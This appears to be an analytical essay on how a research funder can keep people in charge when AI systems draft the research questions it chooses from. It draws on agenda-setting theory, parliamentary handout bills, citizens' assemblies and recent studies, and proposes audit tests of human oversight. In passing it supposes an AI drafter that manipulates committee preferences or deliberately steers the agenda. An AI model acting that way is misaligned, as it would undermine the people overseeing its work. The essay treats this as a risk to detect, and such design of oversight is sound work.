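| It can only accept or refuse, and refusing leaves 0 | 8 |
| It can only accept or refuse, but refusing leaves 2 | 6 |
| Refusing leaves 0 and also causes a delay as bad as 2 more units of distance | 10 |
| It can't tell what a plan would use, and thinks 4 and 10 equally likely | 10 |
| It can write its own plan, with effort as bad as 1 unit of distance | 5 |
| It can amend the drafter's plan at no cost | 4 |

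These cases suggest that the committee has a real choice only if it can add or amend questions and can refuse the drafted ones without much disruption. If refusing would leave agents idle for three months, the drafter can get questions approved that the committee would otherwise reject.

The third condition is independent information. A well-informed committee would refuse a plan for 10 units, since that is 6 away from what it wants and refusing leaves it only 4 away. But if it can't read the plan and thinks 4 and 10 are equally likely, the expected distance is 3, so it accepts and may get 10. Lupia (1992) found a similar effect in a model of referendums. Under some conditions, any uncertainty among voters lets a setter who alone can make proposals force them to choose between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy.

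The fourth condition is that the committee has time to write its own questions, because the power to add them is of little use otherwise. If the committee minds the effort of writing an alternative as much as 1 unit of distance, it will accept a plan for 5. If reading a draft takes one hour and writing a question takes eight, as assumed earlier, a committee that skipped 100 of its 500 drafts would have time to write 12 questions.

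A long menu helps only if its options vary. A committee offered plans for every whole number of units from 0 to 10 could choose its preferred 4, but a committee offered 500 plans between 7 and 8 units could do no better than 7. A second drafter helps if its goal differs from the first's. If its target were 1 unit and each drafter could respond to the other's offers, competition would push both towards 4. Two copies of a model with a target of 10 would have no reason to undercut each other.

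Romer and Rosenthal also warned about zero-base budgeting, in which a programme's funding starts from nothing at each review. It is meant to cut waste, but legislators could accept an inflated budget for a programme they value rather than risk losing it. Rotating priority lists carry the same risk. A fixed end date stops a research area from continuing indefinitely, but whoever drafts its replacement gains power if the area's slots would otherwise stay empty. The funder could reduce that power by deciding in advance that unassigned slots go to questions that people propose.

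Committees have a further weakness when a drafter can keep making proposals. Suppose three members each care only about their own area, and 100 slots are split 33, 33 and 34 among those areas. The drafter proposes 40, 40 and 0, with the other 20 slots going to a fourth area that it favours, and the first two members vote yes. It then proposes 0, 41 and 1, which the second and third members prefer. Finally, it proposes 1, 0 and 2, which the first and third prefer. After these three majority votes, the drafter's area has 97 slots.

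*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that foresight alone doesn't protect members, though it might lead them to refuse the first offer. In a wide range of settings, including the division of a budget, an agenda setter who can propose one change after another gets its favourite outcome from any starting point. Limiting the drafter to one proposal would hold it to 32 slots here, and letting members make their own proposals would remove its monopoly.

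### Handout bills in the House of Commons

The British House of Commons has long combined a lottery for MPs with bills drafted by the government. At the start of each session, a ballot picks 20 MPs who may each introduce a bill on a subject of their choice. Ministers can't take part. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* explains that government departments draft some of these bills and give them to MPs who won a place. These "handout bills" let the government pass minor measures it would otherwise lack time for, and give the MP a bill that ministers will support.

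A place in the ballot is valuable. Of more than 2,500 private members' bills introduced between 2010 and 2024, only 110 became law, and about three-quarters of those came from the ballot. In the 2019–21 session, 395 MPs entered and 7 of the 20 winners' bills became law (Cooper, *Private Members' Bills*). The number was 11 in 2021–22 (UK Parliament, *Private Members' Bill ballot*, 2022), 16 in 2022–23 (Parallel Parliament, *Ballot Bills (PMBs) of the 2022-23 Session*) and 4 in 2023–24, which a general election cut short (Parallel Parliament, *Ballot Bills (PMBs) of the 2023-24 Session*). Over the four sessions, 38 of 80 ballot bills became law.

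Government-drafted bills have accounted for most successes, at least in some periods. Charles Walker, who chaired the Commons Procedure Committee, told MPs in 2013 that some 90% of the private members' bills then becoming law were really government handouts. He was arguing for reform and gave a round number. His figure also leaves out bills that failed, so it doesn't show what share of ballot winners accept a handout. If about 90% of the 16 successful ballot bills of 2022–23 were handouts, at least 14 of the 20 winners would have introduced one.

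The same debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd September 2013* (2013), included both sides of an argument that also applies to AI drafts. Chris Bryant called the system "completely and utterly dishonest". Paul Beresford pointed out that taking a government bill was "the choice of the private Member". Walker replied that MPs might choose differently if they thought their own bills had a genuine chance.

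The rules support Walker's reply. Winners can write their own bills, and the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, says Commons staff will help all 20 with drafting. But an opponent can talk until the time runs out, and it takes 100 MPs' votes to stop the speech on a Friday, when few attend. A bill that needs public money also needs a resolution that only the government can move. A winner who refuses a handout will probably not get a bill passed, so the government doesn't have to offer much. Some MPs also enter without a bill in mind. Walker praised the ballot as fair and hard to manipulate, yet described whips, who manage each party's votes, steering MPs to sign the ballot book on their way through the voting lobbies. The government could therefore influence who entered and what the winners did with their places, even though the draw was fair.

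Hansard (2016) records another complaint, that the private members' bill system produces either "worthy but boring" handouts or opposition bills that are often poorly thought through. This is a fair argument for expert drafters, and the assisted dying bill shows that MPs can use them without giving up the choice of subject. McKee's *Are private members' bills the best way to decide difficult issues?* describes how Kim Leadbeater introduced the bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, with technical help from civil servants, while the government stayed neutral. Despite this help, her bill ran out of time.

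A bill with almost no chance of passing can still shift the agenda. In 2018 Wera Hobhouse's bill against upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes without consent) was eighth in line for debate, and one MP's objection blocked it. The publicity embarrassed the government, which passed its own version the next year. A funder could make something similar possible by publishing the human-written questions it rejects.

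The right to add a question is of little use if the compute, tools and staff all go to AI-drafted projects, just as the right to introduce a bill is of little use without time to debate it. Unlike an AI drafter, though, a government has won an election and has its own claim to set the agenda.

### Who frames a citizens' assembly's question

Citizens' assemblies show how much people can decide when someone else has written the question. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, give them evidence from experts and ask for recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 such members, and parliament set its five topics, which included abortion. Members couldn't replace a topic with one they thought mattered more, such as housing. On abortion, however, 64% voted to allow it for any reason, which went further than many politicians had expected. In a 2018 referendum, about 66% of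 voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

Questions differ in how much they leave open. In 2020 committees of the House of Commons asked the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The question fixed the date, which some campaigners thought was the main issue. The French climate convention also received a target, to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 in a spirit of social justice, but its 150 members wrote 149 proposals of their own. President Macron rejected three outright, and later legislation weakened others. The French members had more freedom to add ideas, but the government still decided which ones to adopt.

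None of these bodies can be compared with a similar one that was asked a different question about the same subject, so the effect of framing on their answers is unknown. McKee compares two islands that took different routes to assisted dying laws. Jersey's government led the process and consulted a citizens' assembly, while the Isle of Man's process began with a backbencher's bill. The two laws differ on life expectancy, residency and how the drugs are given, but the islands' politics also differ, so the routes may not explain the differences between the laws.

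A research committee choosing from AI-drafted questions is fairly similar to a citizens' assembly, since outsiders control the question and the briefing material in both cases. Assemblies commonly have an advisory group, often with members from opposing sides, to check that material. A funder could ask known critics of its research to check an AI-written list of questions for missing subjects before the committee sees it. However, assembly members usually study one question for several weekends, while a committee with 500 drafts to read can give each only an hour or so.

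### Evidence on AI-drafted proposals and questions

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI use in funding proposals, measures the wording of proposals to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 11 August and covered 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 public awards. The confidential proposals came from two large American universities and included rejected ones, which researchers rarely get to see.

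To learn what AI-assisted writing looks like, Qian and colleagues took abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again, then compared how often particular words appeared in the two versions. They treated the sentences of a later abstract as a mixture,

D = (1 − α) × P + α × Q,

where P describes human-written sentences, Q describes the rewritten ones and α is the share that a language model appears to have changed. Their estimate is the α that best explains the words in the abstract. Among grants from 2023 to 2025, abstracts fell into two groups, one with α near zero and the other around 10% to 15%.

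They then measured how much each abstract differed from those the same agency had funded the year before, using software that represents a text's content as a list of numbers. Abstracts with more signs of AI were more similar to recent awards. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The analysis compared grants held by the same investigator, so the result doesn't simply reflect less original people using more AI.

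Reviewers did not offset this tendency. At NIH, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, while NSF showed no clear relationship. NIH grants with more AI involvement also led to about 5% more papers, but not clearly to more of the most highly cited ones. Qian said in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) that the team can only speculate about the reason. Reviewers may prefer incremental, workable projects, and AI may help applicants write proposals that seem to fit that description. If so, human selection could worsen the bias towards familiar work in a set of AI-drafted questions.

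Like text detection, the study is based only on wording, so it can't show who thought of the questions. Rewriting might also move an abstract closer to recent awards without changing the project, and comparing the 2021 abstracts with their rewritten versions would indicate how much. Investigators may also turn to AI when they are short of time and proposing a routine project. There is fairly strong evidence that AI-assisted proposals read more like past winners, but weaker evidence that AI is making the research itself more alike.

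*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the committee's situation, because people and AI agents voted on the same AI-drafted research questions. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, each proposed 100 important questions for 2026. The models then cut the 600 to 100. A panel of 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents, all with equal votes, cut those to 30. Finally, 10 professors and 30 AI agents chose ten, with each professor's vote counting seven times as much as an agent's. Zhao and colleagues ran a parallel exercise on the main scientific breakthroughs of 2025.

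On the final ballot about AI research, professors and agents agreed more about past breakthroughs than about future questions. The distance between their voting patterns, where 0 means identical, was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. Seven of the ten professors and none of the agents voted for a question about how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable. The weighting gave that question 49 points out of 100. If all votes had counted equally, it would have had 7 out of 40.

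This is a small sample, and the professors may have disagreed with one another about future questions as much as they did with the agents. All 30 voting agents ran on GPT-5, so their votes were not fully independent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that human judgment remains essential for choosing future questions. In their procedure, though, professors took part in only 20 of the 590 eliminations, and models alone made the first 500. AI wrote all the candidate questions, so the study compares preferences among them but can't show what experts would have asked without them.

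In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write project ideas or to judge ideas without knowing which came from an AI system. The judges rated the AI ideas as more novel. But when the system generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, so a long list of AI-drafted questions may offer much less choice than it seems to. In a follow-up in 2025, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, from either a person or the system. When the finished projects were judged, scores had fallen more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas had lost their advantage. Newer models may do better, but a committee that judges ideas only by reading them risks overrating the AI ones.

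Other experiments used tasks that only resemble choosing research questions. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and the opinions they later gave in a survey shifted towards that side. Committee members have more expertise and more at stake than these participants, so the effects on them could be smaller. But the experiments make it plausible that an AI that drafts the questions can change what people want as well as what they can choose. As a simple precaution, members can write down the subjects they care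 about before they read the drafts.

### When AI systems draft every question

Priority lists, reserved budgets, golden tickets and lotteries hold up very differently once the whole pool comes from AI systems.

| Measure | What it still controls | What it no longer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Priority list that people write | How many slots each area gets | Which questions agents pursue within an area |
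| Priority list that AI drafts and people approve | The number of slots per area, if people set it | Which areas people consider at all |
| Reserved budget | How much AI-drafted work the funder supports, if unused slots stay unused | Whether anyone has a question to put in the reserve |
| Golden tickets | Each member's power to overrule the panel | Access to questions outside the pool |
| Partial lottery | Equal chances for the drafts that qualify | The share of slots that goes to people's questions, which is zero |

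A priority list written by people remains mostly effective even when AI systems draft the questions under it. The systems may draft every question about crop disease, but they can't use those slots for projects on faster chips unless someone lets them broaden the definition of the area. The list stops being effective if the committee also picks the areas from an AI-written menu, because an omission from that menu then affects every project under the list. If people have time to write only one document, it should be the priority list.

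A lottery is the safeguard weakened most when AI systems draft all the questions, because only AI drafts can win. The draw also replaces the committee's own choice among the drafts, which may be the last part of the decision that people still make. A lottery is still useful if the committee has reason to think that a drafter is manipulating its preferences, because persuasion can't improve a draft's odds once it has qualified. Drawing the drafter first, then one of its drafts, would add some protection if the models tend to propose different things. If the committee has no reason to suspect manipulation and trusts its own judgment, it should choose the projects itself.

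Golden tickets fall in between. Any of the seven professors could have used one to protect the question about testing standards, but tickets can't be used to fund a question that no model wrote.

An empty reserve is useful because it is awkward for the funder. If 30 slots are set aside for human questions and none arrive, everyone can see that people have stopped proposing research. That warning disappears if the funder returns the slots to the AI pool or accepts AI drafts with a person's name attached. The reserve also makes it easier for the committee to reject a poor menu, because it can spend the money on human questions instead. It is the only one of these measures that pays people to add to the menu.

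The hypothetical funder could restore some of that power without reopening its whole competition. Each of the ten committee members could write one question before seeing any AI drafts, and the funder could guarantee that question a slot and the accompanying compute. At eight hours per question, this would take the committee 80 hours a year, compared with the 500 it spends reading drafts.

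## Testing whether people still set direction

A committee that writes its own questions before reading any AI drafts also leaves a record of what it wanted. An auditor needs that record because it is hard to tell from approvals alone who is in charge. If the invented funder's committee approves nearly everything that its AI drafter ranks highest, the members may be deferring to the ranking, or the ranking may be good. Khosrowi raised the same ambiguity about software forecasts.

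Deference to AI is common enough to take seriously. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells and then saw a program's estimate. On average they moved about halfway towards the program's estimate, whether or not that improved their answer. An expert who first said 20% and then saw 40% would typically settle near 30%. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure, and a committee with 500 drafts to read would also be short of time. But these tasks have right answers and the choice of a research question usually doesn't, so the size of the effect may differ.

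An auditor could run five tests. Only the sealed list and the random assignment of panels help to distinguish whether the committee accepts a draft out of deference or because the draft is good. The others measure how much the drafter influences the agenda or how active the committee is.

### A sealed list

Before the drafter submits anything, the committee writes 100 one-sentence questions and gives them to the auditor. After the funding decisions, the auditor compares the sealed list's overlap with the final agenda to the overlap of the drafter's top 100. Both lists should be the same length, since a list of 500 could never have more than a fifth of its questions funded. The numbers might look like this:

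| Where the question appeared | Questions | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed list and AI top 100 | 30 | 28 |
| Sealed list only | 70 | 12 |
| AI top 100 only | 70 | 55 |
| Only among the other AI drafts | 400 | 5 |

The committee funded 40% of the questions on its own list and 83% of those on the drafter's. The 28 questions on both lists can't be the result of deference to the draft, because members wrote them down before they saw it. Excluding those questions widens the gap, to 17% of the committee's list and 79% of the drafter's.

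The doubt now concerns the 55 projects that only the drafter had proposed. Outside judges could compare them with the 58 sealed questions that lost, without knowing the source of each. If the judges clearly prefer the 55, the members probably recognised better ideas. If the judges see no difference or prefer the 58, the committee has failed the test, because it gave up its own questions for ones that were no better.

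The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Software often treats two texts as the same idea when their similarity score exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed that threshold even when they expressed different ideas. If research questions behaved similarly, then at the 20% rate an unrelated sealed question would match at least one of 20 funded projects in its area by chance about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰, treating the pairs as independent). People who don't know the source of each question should therefore do the matching. They could also match topics, questions and methods separately, much as *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares decisions at each stage of a project.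 The agents it tested often failed to recover key decisions behind 152 prominent machine-learning papers, so a match on the broad topic may hide differences in the question and method.

Low overlap can also mislead. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared proposals by people working with AI with proposals by people working with other people. The two sets addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, although experts scored them nearly equally. To learn how much overlap to expect, the auditor could have each half of the committee seal its own list, then compare the two. The test also fails to detect earlier influence. If members ask a chatbot for ideas before they write, the sealed list will contain some of the drafter's preferences.

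### Swapping the drafter

To measure how much the agenda depends on one supplier, the auditor gives a second model the same instructions and lets half the committee choose from its drafts. Two drafts from the same model also differ, so the auditor uses that variation as a baseline. The result is bad if the agenda changes much more between models than between repeated drafts by one model.

The auditor has to look at what is chosen within each research area. In Fujimura's runs, the country changed after the model changed, and a count of slots per area would not have shown this.

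An unchanged agenda doesn't prove human control either, since the two models may propose similar research. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models to suggest hypotheses that would extend published papers. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one model raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science, and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. Their similarity measure follows *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Schaeffer and colleagues criticise for comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. The convergence may therefore be weaker than it looks, though Schaeffer and colleagues also found some convergence that their stricter baseline didn't explain.

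The auditor can avoid this problem by making the drafts differ on purpose. One draft might contain 20 more questions on crop disease and 20 fewer on irrigation than the other. If the committee's agenda then has 18 more projects on crop disease, 90% of the change in the draft has carried over to the agenda. That would be alarming if the sealed lists showed a firm preference between the subjects, but harmless if members thought them equally important.

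### Leaving out valued questions

To test whether a committee notices gaps in a draft, the auditor picks ten questions that members have said they value, removes them from the draft and records how many the committee restores. *Known Good, Known Bad*, a 2026 protocol for checking AI judgment in science, uses the same principle. In it, people establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference, introduce one known change and then see who finds it.

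If the committee restores none of the ten omitted questions, it has failed, but ten questions give only a rough estimate of how badly. A committee that restores 26% of missing questions on average would still miss all ten about 5% of the time.

The protocol's comparison of a neutral request with an explicit request to audit would also be useful here. Suppose members restore one question in ten when the auditor just hands them the draft, but eight in ten when asked to look for gaps. Then they know what they want and only need a reminder to check. If they restore few in both cases, they may have lost interest in their earlier questions or have no time to think about them.

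Members should agree to such tests in advance but not know when one will happen. The auditor must return the missing questions before any money is spent. A committee that expects a test will look harder than usual. The test also cannot cover a valuable question that nobody on the committee has thought of, so a perfect score shows only that members can protect the interests they already have.

### Counting rejections, additions and reasons

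The easiest test uses records the funder should already keep. An auditor counts how many drafts the committee rejected, how many questions it added and how often it gave its own reasons.

Rejections are the least useful of these. With 500 drafts and 100 slots, the committee must reject at least 400, and a drafter could make it look stricter by adding poor questions. Additions count for more if they receive money and compute. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but lack its substance. It recommends checking the quality of reviewers' overrides and whether they could change outcomes. It would be a clear warning if, over a year, the committee funded no question of its own, never departed far from the drafter's ranking and copied its reasons from the drafter's summaries.

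Having to write down reasons can improve decisions as well as record them. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students received eight AI suggestions for revising a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who only had to choose accepted 65%. Both groups accepted the sound suggestions about equally often. But many of the reasons were superficial, and a committee member could ask an AI system to write better ones.

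The counts can mislead in both directions, because a very good draft needs few changes and a committee that knows the auditor is counting can add a few token questions. The auditor should therefore read a sample of the approvals closely, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, as well as the cases where members disagreed with the drafter.

### Assigning panels at random

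Random assignment gives the best evidence of how AI drafts affect what panels fund. Each panel first seals a list of its own questions. The auditor then draws lots to decide which panels will see AI drafts, and gives the others the same number of human-written candidates, perhaps from earlier competitions. The main measure is the share of its sealed questions that each panel later funds. The numbers are kept equal because a panel with 500 extra candidates would fund fewer of its own questions even if it judged every one on merit.

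If the shares are similar, the AI drafts probably aren't displacing people's preferences, however many drafts the panels approve. If the share is much lower among panels that saw AI drafts, outside judges should compare the resulting agendas without knowing which panels saw them. A lower share with no gain in quality is a failure. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) shows one way to hide whether a proposal came from a person or an AI. It put 32 proposals, eight from people and 24 from AI assistants, into the same one-page template and corrected the spelling and grammar of the human ones.

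If the funder randomises each decision, a panel may see an AI draft on Monday and none on Tuesday, but it will still remember Monday's ideas. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this design gives biased estimates when people adapt to the advice, and report that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such adaptation. They propose that some people always get advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. Panels that lose the AI drafts after a year would be especially informative for the funder. If they now write worse questions than panels that never had drafts, people are losing the skill they would need to return to human drafting.

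Effects can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. A one-month trial could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about the second year.

### What 100 slots can show in a year

Suppose panels without AI drafts fund half of their sealed-list questions, and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 30% among panels that see them. By convention, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call its power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent decisions needed in each arm, meaning with or without AI drafts, is roughly

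(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

With one sealed question per slot, the hypothetical funder has only 50 decisions in each arm, which gives it about a 55% chance of detecting the fall. For an 80% chance with this sample size, the share would have to fall from 50% to about 24%.

The real position is worse because decisions by the same people aren't independent. If each of the ten members acts as a panel and fills ten slots, a member who trusts the drafter will tend to do so in all ten decisions. With m decisions per panel and a correlation of r between them, the trial needs

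1 + (m − 1) × r

times as many decisions. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement from 90 to about 171 per arm, or nearly three and a half years of slots. Using the same ten members every year would add less information than recruiting new ones, so the trial would take longer still.

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, explain why trials of funding methods often have too little data. A call that attracts 100 applications might involve 300 applicants and produce 400 reviews, but lead to only ten awards. That is plenty of data for a trial of how reviewers behave, but very little for a trial of what the funded projects achieve. In their worked example, a British health programme tests whether a lottery increases the benefit to patients by a moderate amount, 0.4 standard deviations. The trial needs 264 funded studies,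 or 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. Four panels that together supply 180 suitable applications a year would take 7.3 years to allocate the money, and the final results would arrive in about year 17.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) randomly assigned AI feedback to preprints from 150 fields and tracked their authors' publications for a year. A single funder makes too few decisions for a trial that large, but it could pool its trial with other funders' if they all used the same definitions and measured the same outcomes.

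In one year, the funder could learn whether its committee almost never restores missing questions, whether a deliberately altered draft changes the agenda, and whether AI drafts have a very large effect on people's choices. It couldn't rule out a moderate effect, and it would learn almost nothing about whether questions proposed by people or by AI lead to better research.

A funder can make some comparisons without running a trial. Stafford and colleagues suggest shadow experiments, in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and calculates what a lottery would have done with the same proposals. The invented funder could check whether its committee picks human-proposed questions more or less often than a lottery would, without changing any awards. Stafford (2025), in *Randomisation in funding allocation*, counts these as experiments if the funder declares the main outcome and analysis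 in advance and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. A private laboratory might find the commitment to publish harder to accept.

### A lottery as a comparison group

The committee's funding choices distort the comparison between the later results of human-proposed and AI-proposed projects. If members are suspicious of AI drafts and fund only the best of them, the AI projects will do better on average even when the two pools of proposals are equally good. If members defer to the AI drafter, they will fund weak AI projects too, and the AI projects will do worse on average.

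A lottery removes this distortion. Before the committee chooses anything, the funder could draw 20 projects at random from the qualified human-proposed questions and 20 from the qualified AI-proposed ones. The committee would then fill the other 60 slots from the rest. Each drawn group is a random sample of its pool, so a difference between the two groups can't be due to the committee's taste. The funder can also compare the drawn projects with the ones the committee picked. If the AI-proposed projects that the committee picked do no better than those drawn by lot, the committee has added little by choosing among them.

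The draw decides which questions receive money but not who thought of them, so the result applies only to questions that passed the threshold. False claims of human authorship would also make the difference harder to detect. With 20 projects in each group, the funder could reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Five annual rounds would reduce this to 0.4.

The funder should also check whether anyone studied the losing questions without its support. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) similarly followed losing as well as winning researchers in New Zealand's lottery. The estimated effect of winning was compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to 39% more.

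All of this depends on people choosing the outcome measures before the draw. Suppose an AI system proposes to judge projects by whether they improve a public benchmark within a year. Suitable benchmarks exist for 80% of the AI-proposed questions but only 30% of the human-proposed ones, and half of the projects with a benchmark improve it. The AI projects would then succeed 40% of the time and the human ones 15%, although both groups did equally well where the measure applied. Even if the lottery worked perfectly, the comparison would not show which group's projects were better. This could happen without bad intent, since a model that tends to propose measurable questions will probably also propose measures that suit them.

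*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) draws a related lesson from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find faults. An easily computed signal guides the search, and a separate, protected check determines whether a fault is real. Most automated research systems use one score for both jobs. By the same reasoning, AI drafters could use whatever scores help them find questions, but people should control the measures later used to judge whether the questions were good.

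People can choose poor measures too. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre describes an evaluation of the Austrian lottery programme, 1000 Ideas. About a quarter of the award holders said their projects had failed to achieve their original aims, but some of these failures produced new methods or collaborations that counts of papers and citations would miss. Citations also varied more across the programme's projects than across conventional grants. A funder that compared only averages could overlook the rare successes it hoped for when it backed unusual questions.

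### Responses to a failed test

The easiest response is to change the model's instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made models' answers more varied by their measures, so the funder should try this before it replaces a supplier. It should then run the test again, because a more varied draft may still leave out the same subjects. The later steps in the table take more of people's time, and the hours shown are rough estimates for the invented funder.

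| Response | Extra human time | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the drafter's instructions | A few hours | The drafts are narrow or repeat themselves |
| Require a written reason for each approval | 17 hours (ten minutes for each of 100 projects) | Members approve drafts without explaining why |
| Have outside critics look for missing subjects | 64 hours (four critics for two days each) | Nobody restores the omitted questions |
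| Guarantee each member a slot for a question of their own | 80 hours, plus ten slots | Members abandon sealed questions for drafts that are no better |
| Have people write the questions in half of the areas | 400 hours | AI drafts sharply change what panels choose, with no gain in quality |
| Suspend AI drafting and choose again | 800 hours, plus the delay | Cheaper steps have failed, or the drafter seems to be steering on purpose |

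Written reasons probably help less than the student experiment suggests, because committee members have far more to read than the students, who had eight suggestions. Asking members to record their own view first is also worthwhile, but the pathology experts did that and still moved halfway towards the program's answer.

A suspected attempt to steer the agenda justifies going straight to the last row. The funder should also review projects already under way, since a drafter that had shaped this year's agenda probably shaped last year's too. It can do this only if it has kept both money for human questions and people who still know how to write them.
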